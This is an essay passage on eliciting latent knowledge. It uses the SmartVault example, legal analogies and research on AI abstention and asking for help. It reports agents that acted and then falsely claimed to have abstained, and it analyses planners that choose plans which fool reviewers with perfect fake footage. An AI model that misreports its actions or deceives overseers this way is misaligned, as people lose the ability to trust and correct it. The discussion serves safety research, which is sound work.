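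The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, and the agent knows in advance which family of patterns to consider. The agent mostly follows its best current guess at the mentor's rule, but it asks the mentor if the mentor has not already chosen the proposed action in a sufficiently similar case. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and asking keeps each remaining mistake from being too dangerous. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks go to zero.

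In that model, the agent's performance depends on the situations it meets, but an action need not determine which situation comes next. The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), studies an agent whose actions can change the world permanently and which must also do something useful. In one example, the agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. It cannot find out which is which by trying them, but one question to the mentor can settle it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those in the first paper, an agent can achieve nearly the mentor's average reward while needing help in a shrinking share of situations.

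How fast this share shrinks depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The main factor in the bound on the share is *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)) in the first paper and *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)) in the sequel. The table gives these factors for a million situations. The full bounds include other terms, so the figures show how the need for help scales, not how often a real system would ask.

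| Dimensions | First paper | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

With ten dimensions, halving the sequel's factor would take 2²² (about four million) times as many situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions is "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with existing data would help considerably, since the agent wouldn't have to learn everything by asking.

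Asking people about even a small share of a system's decisions can create a lot of work. If a system making a million decisions a day asked about 1% of them and each answer took ten minutes, answering would occupy about 208 people working eight-hour days.

A more basic problem for ELK is that the guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent that copies a mistaken mentor has no regret. If the footage is false and the owner would approve a plan that loses the diamond, asking her doesn't help. The agent must also recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. The theorems assume a suitable measure of similarity, but finding one is much of the difficulty in both law and ELK. For example, a real diamond and a perfect fake are very similar if the agent compares footage, but very different if it compares what is on the pedestal.

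### Keep things as they are

Courts can give themselves time with an interim order, which preserves the existing state of affairs until the judge has heard enough to decide. In the Texas case, the parents first got a temporary restraining order. According to FOX 26's *Houston family seeks more time for toddler hospitalized after Memorial Day drowning*, the two sides then agreed that testing could go ahead but supportive care would continue until a hearing on 11 June.

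A judge later granted the parents a temporary injunction, and they moved their daughter to a hospital in Louisiana. AP's *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026) reports that she died in August after her breathing tubes were removed. A group that supported the family said the case had given them two extra months with her.

Waiting also had drawbacks. AP reports that the Texas hospital had asked 36 other hospitals about a transfer. All but one refused, and that one would consider her only after a brain death test. Delaying the test could therefore delay the treatment her parents wanted. A bioethicist told WTOP News that without a clear line between life and death, intensive care units would lose capacity to treat patients who might recover.

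US courts therefore don't simply choose whatever leaves things unchanged. They usually consider how likely the applicant is to win, whether she would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, what the order would do to the other side, and the public interest. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a federal appeals court expressed the central comparison as a formula. A judge should grant the order if

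*p* × *H*_refuse > (1 − *p*) × *H*_grant,

where *p* is the probability that the applicant is right, *H*_refuse is the harm of wrongly refusing her, and *H*_grant is the harm of wrongly granting the order.

An AI could use the same formula. Suppose a fire breaks out in a vault, and the AI can put it out with a gas that would kill anyone inside. The AI thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody is in there. A person could check in ten minutes, but by then the fire will have destroyed the contents. If the owner considers a death 1,000 times as bad as losing the contents, the AI should wait, because the expected loss from wrongly releasing the gas is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, while the expected loss from wrongly waiting is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

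The calculation relies on an honest report of the chance that someone is inside, so it doesn't avoid the ELK problem. It also assumes that "waiting" is well defined. A ventilator keeps running only because people keep treating the patient, and an AI that stops sending instructions to a power grid changes the grid. A system with a different ontology might be wrong about what people would count as leaving things alone. Developers would need to specify a holding action in advance for each important setting, and test it.

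An agent must also stop when it receives a warning. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should. In 74% of the failures that arose during a task, a tool had already returned the warning sign to the agent. In 115 cases, the agent acted and then claimed to have abstained.

Instructions can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), two models that control robots abstained in 18.2% and 15.4% of cases by default, and in 90.8% and 88.3% when the prompt explicitly presented abstaining as valid. Such a prompt would help a lot when warning signs are visible, provided the models still carried out the tasks they should.

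Kentucky now has a rule of this kind for surgeons. LEX 18's *What Kentucky's new organ donation law means for patients and families* reports that medical teams must pause organ recovery if a patient shows signs of life or a change in neurological status. A man who woke up while a team was preparing to take his organs inspired the law. The rule is simple to follow because the team can see these signs, whereas the vault's owner would see nothing wrong if a plan left perfect footage.

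### When waiting also kills

Sometimes no temporary measure is safe. In *Re A* (2000), the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether doctors could separate conjoined twin girls against their parents' wishes. Separation would kill the weaker twin almost at once. Without it, doctors expected both to die within months, so an order to leave things as they were would have meant choosing that outcome.

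The court allowed the operation about six weeks after the twins were born, and the stronger twin survived. The three judges wrote long opinions and agreed on the result, but for different legal reasons. One of them also limited the decision's authority to very similar circumstances. So a court can give full reasons even when the stakes are grave. But this court had several weeks, and both sides could understand the medical evidence.

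Courts often explain less when they have less time. The US Supreme Court handles many emergency applications without oral argument, on limited briefing, and sometimes without giving any reasons. But in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), it said that its interim orders should inform how lower courts handle similar requests. When an order gives no reasons, a lower court knows who won for the moment but has to guess which features of the case mattered. Training a model on yes-or-no answers similarly gives it outcomes without showing which features mattered.

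An AI could write a thousand pages of reasons in the time a judge needs for one, so its trade-off is somewhat different. The limit is how much people have time to read. Courts' emergency practice suggests treating an AI's fast rulings as provisional and keeping them out of the training data until someone has reviewed them. Otherwise a guess made under pressure could become a precedent for every later case.

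### People who look for the gap

All of these cases came from accident, illness or new technology. A different problem arises when somebody designs a case to fit the words of a rule but defeat its purpose. Courts know this problem best from tax avoidance.

Evelyn Gregory, the taxpayer in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), owned a company that held valuable shares in another company. If her company had handed her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, had the shares moved into it, and dissolved it within a week. She received the shares when it dissolved, sold them and paid the lower tax on capital gains. The statute let shares change hands tax-free in a corporate reorganization, and each step matched its definition of one.

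The US Supreme Court ruled against her. It accepted that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their taxes, but held that this was not the kind of transaction the statute was meant to cover, because the new company had no business purpose and existed only to pass the shares on to her. The court asked what the transaction did apart from saving tax, so it didn't need a list of forbidden schemes.

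Later courts developed this into the economic substance doctrine, but disagreed about the exact test. In 2010 Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A transaction that fails this test brings a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts.

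Such a standard can cover schemes nobody has thought of yet. It is less predictable than a precise rule, and advisers can respond by adding just enough genuine business to make a scheme look respectable. But the tax authority can demand documents, question the people involved and collect the money years later. If a scheme succeeds, the legislature can change the law to stop later taxpayers from using it.

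A similar test for the SmartVault would accept a plan only if it protects the diamond apart from its effect on the footage. This test describes well what the owner wants, and it would exclude faking the camera picture, just as *Gregory* excluded the week-old company. But to apply it, the owner needs to know what the plan does to the diamond, which is what she was trying to find out. The court in *Gregory* knew every step of the transaction and only had to decide how to classify it.

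### A planner with more patience than its reviewers

The SmartVault's search favours any plan whose forecast footage looks good, so it can choose a plan that deceives reviewers without intending to. Suppose one possible plan in a million would lose the diamond but leave perfect footage. Reviewers who inspect 10,000 plans at random have about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. A planner that searches a billion plans will find about 1,000. If plans that keep the diamond safe sometimes leave a scratch or a shadow in the footage, the planner may rank the plans that lose it highest.

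The error rate on random plans is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on the plan the system chooses. A reporter might give correct answers for 999,999 of every million plans, and the search could still select the one it gets wrong. Taxpayers also search for gaps in the law, but a human adviser can try only a limited number of schemes and usually has to explain the chosen one to a client.

This is a good reason to ask how a reporter performs in the worst case, as Christiano and colleagues do. They add that a method that works for human-level AI may fail soon after systems surpass that level, which might leave people with little warning and little time to develop another. They also think it may be easier to find an algorithm that works in the worst case than one that works in practice, because researchers can test ideas quickly on simple imagined examples instead of waiting for experiments.

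They organize this as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a consistent situation in which that training could produce a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely.

In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 software weaknesses. The operator exploits one, and an observer who thinks of only three others misses it. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong in training and loses points. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100. This reporter passes the training, but misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

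The builder can next use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. This might work, but the breaker points out that explaining a discovery to people could take far more computing power than training a predictor to use it, in which case people would still lag behind the predictor. Finally, the builder can search directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. In the worst case, that model contains nothing recognizable as a diamond or a robber, so people could use it to predict the footage but still couldn't say whether the diamond was gone.

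The standard is demanding, but it covers only reports of plain facts, not rulings on borderline cases. To win, the breaker must show that the system understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows the answer is wrong. A borderline case, such as a diamond in a crack, therefore doesn't count.

One can still object that this rejects methods that would work well on any system people actually build. Legislatures pass tax laws even when people can imagine ways around them. Christiano and colleagues accept that their test cases are simplified and real systems will be messier. They think the messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier, but they have not shown this. The objection is strongest where people discover failures quickly and can repair the damage, and much weaker for a system that searches a billion plans and may choose one whose failure nobody can see.

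## Does an AI have to settle unclear cases at all?

A reporter can call the diamond in the crack a borderline case and stop there, but a judge usually has to decide. Since 1804, Article 4 of the French Civil Code has made a judge liable to prosecution for denial of justice if she refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Judges elsewhere mostly have the same duty, without the threat of prosecution. If the judge ruled only that the case was unclear, the scooter rider wouldn't know whether she had to pay her fine.

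International law has a well-known exception. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in 1996 that this would generally be unlawful, but that it "cannot conclude definitively" whether the same holds in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote decided it. Rosalyn Higgins dissented, objecting that a court should not leave such a question unanswered. Vladlen Vereshchetin defended the result because the court was giving an advisory opinion on the law and had no actual dispute to resolve.

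A reporter is more like the advisory court, because its job is to report, and "unclear" can be an accurate report. The SmartVault's search could accept only plans for which the reporter answers "yes", which would give "unclear" the same effect as "no". The owner then gets a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal, and nobody has to decide whether a crack in the outer wall belongs to the vault. Courts do something similar with facts, since a judge who cannot tell what happened finds against the side with the burden of proof.

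### When "unclear" is already a warning

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation, which covers only questions with a clear answer, is enough to use powerful AI safely. They argue that people mainly need such systems to keep them alive and well while they work out what else they want. In a future that is going well, it is clear that the people in it are alive. If a plan leads to a future where this is unclear, something has already gone wrong, and people should reject the plan whatever the right answer is.

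This argument works well for plans the AI could choose, provided that some of the other plans have clear outcomes. It is weaker for unclear cases that arise by accident. When the two-year-old in Texas nearly drowned, something had certainly gone wrong, but her doctors still had to know whether the law would count her as dead. They could not avoid the question by picking a different plan. Christiano and colleagues could reply that people can rule on such cases themselves, as they do now, if the AI gives them the facts. That seems right, but the AI then has to report facts that bear on the ruling, even though it does not make the ruling.

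### How did it get there?

The facts they most want concern causes. Suppose the cameras show healthy people going about their lives. Normally that is because healthy people are in front of working cameras. But someone could have replaced the camera feed or the people, or put tiny computers in control of some of their neurons. In each case the footage could still look normal, but only because someone had worked to make it look that way. A reporter that can distinguish the ordinary history from these others may not need to settle many questions about what things are.

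Christiano and colleagues test this on three borderline cases. In the first, an AI describes the world as fundamental fields that change constantly, and a person asks whether this is the chair she sat in a minute ago. The AI should say yes, although nothing in its physics stays the same for a minute. In her picture of the world, the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05 because it's the same chair and nothing has happened to it. That explanation is plainly false if someone swapped the chair for a lookalike in between. It is just as false if someone replaced the chair piece by piece, like the planks of the ship of Theseus in the old puzzle. People can disagree about whether the result is the same chair, but the AI can leave that open and still say that somebody has been replacing the parts.

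The second case concerns a word from a mistaken theory. The AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its owners blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party and the owners use "miasma" for whatever causes such clusters, the AI should say that miasma was present. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that there was none, because the illness only happened to follow the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzier here, and they would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of a method. Even the right answer could mislead, because an owner who hears that miasma was present may burn incense to sweeten the air, which does nothing about a virus.

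In the third case, someone has told an AI to make a strawberry from scratch, and a red object is now on the plate. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the reporter needn't say whether this is one. The owner can instead ask how it got there. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and she can follow this chain back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. For the object on the plate, the nearest explanation in her terms may be that the atoms came together by chance, or that something happened that she cannot understand. From either explanation she can learn that the object didn't grow on a plant, though not how the AI made it.

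This works best when people already know what the normal history is. A new drug or an artificial kidney has no normal history, and an honest account of how a superhuman system designed it might consist mostly of steps nobody understands. An owner who rejected everything with an unfamiliar history would avoid fake strawberries but would also reject the artificial kidney.

### Leave it to later people

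Some questions have no clear answer in anybody's present concepts, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues want to leave these to people's future selves, who may be wiser. Judges sometimes do much the same when they decide a case on narrow grounds and leave the wider question to a later court. The AI cannot simply wait, though, because its actions now affect what those people will be able to choose. Christiano and colleagues therefore sketch a way to evaluate an action by forecasting a chain of people:

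1. For each action it is considering, the AI forecasts what the owner will be like tomorrow.
2. The owner asks narrow questions about these possible versions of herself and picks the one she would most trust with the next decision. For example, she would probably prefer a version who has eaten to one who has missed a meal.
3. The AI forecasts whom that version would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
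4. It judges the original action by how much it predicts the last person in the chain would like it.

The AI needs to know that people will want to be alive and to have resources and options, whatever they decide to do with them, but it doesn't have to predict this last person's opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy while the AI pursues complicated plans on their behalf, and that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly do the basics and wait.

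Small errors could add up along the chain. If each daily handover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing an error that nobody later corrected, the chance of getting through 30 years without one would be about e^(−1.1), or one in three. Christiano and colleagues reply that people run this risk anyway, because what they choose today shapes who they will be tomorrow. This is a fair reply about gradual change, but the proposal also needs an AI that can forecast the choices honestly.

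### An advertisement for paperclips

A more serious objection, which Christiano and colleagues raise themselves, is that someone could influence the people in the chain in ways that narrow questions don't reveal. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines have nudged a neuron in his brain. People expect no explanation for his answer except chance, so narrow elicitation would not flag the machines. If she asks for the capital of France and a machine makes him say "Paris", narrow elicitation can flag it, because the explanation people expect, that he learned it at school, is plainly false. The method therefore protects only the parts of Bob's behaviour that people can already explain, and a clever manipulator would target the rest.

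In their main example, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, after a series of choices that each look reasonable, the viewer decides to devote his life to making paperclips. Looking back, he can't find the moment when anything went wrong.

They reply that he could have watched any of many advertisements, and beforehand he had no strong preference among them. Suppose there were 1,000. In 999 of the resulting futures he thinks the paperclip project is a bad idea, and in one he loves it. An AI that follows his average view across the futures that looked equally good to him in advance will disregard the one in which he loves it. The advantage is that nobody has to understand how the advertisement works, or even notice that it was manipulative.

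Averaging can also go wrong without a manipulator. If most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad without obvious symptoms, ordinary air would be a rare exception and the average would favour the views of the mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions like those people are used to. The average also depends on which futures are included. If paperclip companies had made 900 of the 1,000 advertisements, the paperclip enthusiasts might be the majority. The AI would also have to answer questions about what might have happened if other people or AI systems had acted differently, which Christiano and colleagues say may remain an open problem even if ELK is solved. They describe the whole approach as their current best guess.

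### When the examples run out

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on this problem for years, doubts that an AI can avoid extending human concepts. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a short introduction, he and his co-authors argue that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of features that usually occur together (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023). When those features no longer occur together, the old definition stops working. They call this model splintering, and one of their examples is how medicine separated a stopped heart from the other signs of death. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They compare it to how parliaments clarify concepts for new situations.

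On this view, abstention only postpones the problem, because the world keeps changing and training data never cover all of it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a set of images in which smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and other people have "sad". An AI rewarded for happy images can follow either the faces or the text. If it later learns to change the text, it can no longer treat the two as the same thing. Armstrong wants it to notice this and generate several candidates for its goal.

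The AI could then ask people which candidate they meant, or look for an action that does reasonably well on all of them. Armstrong mentions one rough method, which is to add up the logarithms of the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan scores 100 on the first reading of "flourishing" and 1 on the second, while another plan scores 30 on both. Adding the scores puts the first plan ahead, 101 to 60. Adding their base-10 logarithms gives the first plan 2 + 0 = 2 and the second about 1.48 + 1.48 = 2.96, so the AI picks the second plan, which does reasonably well on both readings.

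Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that this method fails when the readings are exact opposites. For example, someone might want a high bank balance, or a high balance until a certain date and a low one afterwards. After that date, no compromise satisfies both readings. Armstrong agreed that the method breaks down for strictly opposed goals, but said an AI should ignore a reading that suddenly reverses for no reason, unless something in the person's behaviour suggests it.

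Armstrong is clearly right that an AI would be useless if it refused every case unlike its training examples, but many extensions are trivial. A car in a new colour, to use his example, is obviously still a car. He puts such cases on a continuum with deep changes in physics. Narrow elicitation has to handle cases at the easy end and can abstain at the difficult end. Armstrong mentions a similar option for human rights. Intelligent chimpanzees or surviving Neanderthals would make it much harder to say who has them, but people could decide not to create such edge cases. The remaining disagreement is about how many important questions lie towards the difficult end. Whether people are flourishing is often such a question, but whether the diamond is in the vault usually isn't.

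### A machine that extends every concept

One argument aims to show that no automatic method could safely extend human concepts even a little. Imagine a method that takes answers from easy cases, which people have checked, and produces a reporter with two guarantees:

1. The reporter never says yes when the true answer is no.
2. It says yes, correctly, in at least one case outside the easy ones.

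If such a method existed, one could add the new case to the easy ones and run the method again. The next reporter would cover at least one more case. As long as each round added a new case, the process might eventually answer every question correctly, starting from only a limited set of facts that people could check.

That would be surprising, because some of the later questions depend on what people care about. Suppose a surgical robot is considering a plan that would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog could no longer digest ordinary food and would starve. The same operation would not harm a diamond. If the first answers covered only simple matters of fact, it is hard to see how the method could have learned that mirroring matters for dogs but not for diamonds. So a method with both guarantees probably doesn't exist.

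The argument falls short of a formal contradiction and has three gaps. First, a process can go on forever without covering everything. If the first round extends a concept by one step, the second by half a step and the third by a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds two steps. Second, the guarantee against false positives has to be perfect. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a false yes to the training answers, the chance of 100 rounds without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Third, repetition doesn't create evidence, so if the first answers and the system's existing knowledge of the world don't settle the case of the mirrored dog, a hundred rounds won't settle it.

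The most important gap in the argument concerns which cases the method has to cover. The argument assumes that each round can extract useful information from some predictor, however far the easy set has grown. This may be reasonable if the cases include only those with a clear answer, but then the process would end with correct answers to questions that were clear all along, which is not a very strange result. If the cases also include those in which the meaning of the question depends on people's values, the assumption was doubtful from the start. The argument therefore shows that a reporter which extends a concept has to stop at the right point, but it does not refute narrow elicitation.

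### Learning to say "I don't know"

Computer scientists have long studied systems that can decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework in which a learning system may output "I don't know" but must be accurate whenever it answers. After an "I don't know", it can learn from the correct answer.

The simplest way for an AI to leave unclear cases unsettled is to keep a list of candidate rules and answer only when all the remaining ones give the same answer. Suppose a park bans every vehicle whose top speed is at or above an unstated limit, set in whole kilometres per hour. A court has admitted a vehicle with a top speed of 8 km/h and banned one with a top speed of 20 km/h. The limit could be any whole number from 9 to 20, so 12 rules remain. All of them admit a 6 km/h mobility aid and ban a 30 km/h moped. Six ban a 14 km/h scooter and six admit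 it, so the system outputs "I don't know", and the court's ruling on the scooter then eliminates six of the rules.

Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the system will say it at most 11 times. If it always guessed with the majority of the remaining rules instead, it would make at most three mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates. Risking three mistakes to avoid up to 11 interruptions may be worthwhile if the penalty for a mistake is a fine, but probably not if the mistakes are irreversible.

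In 2016 Jessica Taylor and colleagues listed this sort of ability as a research problem for AI alignment, under the name inductive ambiguity identification. A system should detect when its training data don't determine how to classify a new case, and tell its developers.

How useful this is depends on which candidate rules the system considers. A system that considered all 4,096 rules that fitted the court's past rulings about the park would say "I don't know" about every kind of object the court had not yet ruled on. It would never make a mistake, but it would only repeat the court's rulings. A shorter list lets the system answer more questions, but if the right rule is missing, it can be confidently wrong. For example, a system that considers only speed will admit a very slow lorry.

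### Models that notice and answer anyway

Language models don't keep an explicit list of rules, but researchers can test whether they decline questions they shouldn't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 collections. One question asked how much medicine to give a dog and included the prescribed dose per kilogram, but not her weight. Others had false premises, unknown answers or answers that depend on personal opinion.

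Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Further training to reason step by step made models worse at it, by 24% on average. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, or made up the missing information. The models tested included GPT-4o and o1, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

Later experiments suggest that recognizing that a question is unanswerable and declining to answer it are separate skills. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 83 people and found that every reasoning model abstained less reliably than the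 people did. On questions with missing information, the models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning anyway. When Tsvilodub and colleagues trained small models with a reward that penalized reasoning beyond that point, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

Ordinary training helps to explain why models guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of success is better than "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a safe fallback a reward *c* between 0 and 1. An attempt with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so it is better than the fallback only if *p* is greater than *c*. At *c* = 0.8, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

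But when Arora and colleagues trained directly on this reward, models often collapsed into always taking the fallback. Once a model almost always falls back, it gets hardly any signal that would lead it to try again. They replaced the average reward with

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error).

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only 0.001 to the average number of successes, but it adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm of that chance, so the incentive to solve the problem stays strong.

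On difficult competition mathematics, the most cautious setting reduced a small model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so the model must have declined at least 73% of the problems. The effect carried over in part to AbstentionBench, although the model had trained only on mathematics. In the game Minesweeper, a reward for stopping safely raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%.

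These are encouraging results for small models, but they mostly concern missing information or a lack of ability. The dog's owner could supply its weight, and a better mathematician could solve the problem, but nobody can look up whether a crack counts as part of the vault. Arora and colleagues' method also needs a reliable way to mark each attempt as a success or an error. A borderline case has no correct mark, and if tampering is flawless, the person marking would get it wrong.

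### Can a system find the edge of a concept it doesn't have?

Hart's judge can tell that the toy car is a hard case because she knows what people usually mean by "vehicle". A system might recognize some hard cases with less knowledge than that. Armstrong describes images that show either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one. A computer could use hundreds, since any single stroke is enough to sort the images correctly. If it then sees unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1, it can learn that the two digits vary separately while the strokes within each digit stay together. It still can't tell which digit people care about, but it can ask whether it is the upper or the lower one. A system could similarly detect that past vehicles had both an engine and a high speed, and that the new scooter has only one of these features.

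However, every case is new in some respect. Filan pointed out that the record of Bitcoin transactions gets longer almost every day, so a concept could in principle break down, or "splinter", with each addition. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that people use judgment to decide which changes are irrelevant. A system without that judgment would abstain far too often. Thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion possible combinations, and a million checked answers would cover at most 0.1% of them.

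It would be enough for the reporter to identify a region well inside the concept and abstain everywhere else. For example, it could refuse all questions about mirror images, and few diamond owners would object. It doesn't need to find the exact line between clear and unclear cases, which is itself unclear. In the row of tyres from new to bald, no tyre is obviously the first doubtful one.

To stay well inside a concept, though, a system needs a measure of how far a case is from the ordinary ones, and the measure has to reflect what people care about. A mirror-image copy of a healthy dog has the same distance between every pair of atoms, so a system that compared only those distances would find no difference between the two dogs, even though the copy is going to starve. The further the AI's ontology is from ours, the less reason we have to expect that a small change in its terms will be a small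 change in ours.

Developers could try to teach the difference by having people label some cases "unclear" and training the reporter on those labels as well. But a human simulator would pass this training by predicting when someone watching the footage would hesitate. It would abstain when a smudge on the lens made a safe diamond hard to see. If tampering hid a theft completely, it would say the diamond was safe, because a viewer would have no doubts.
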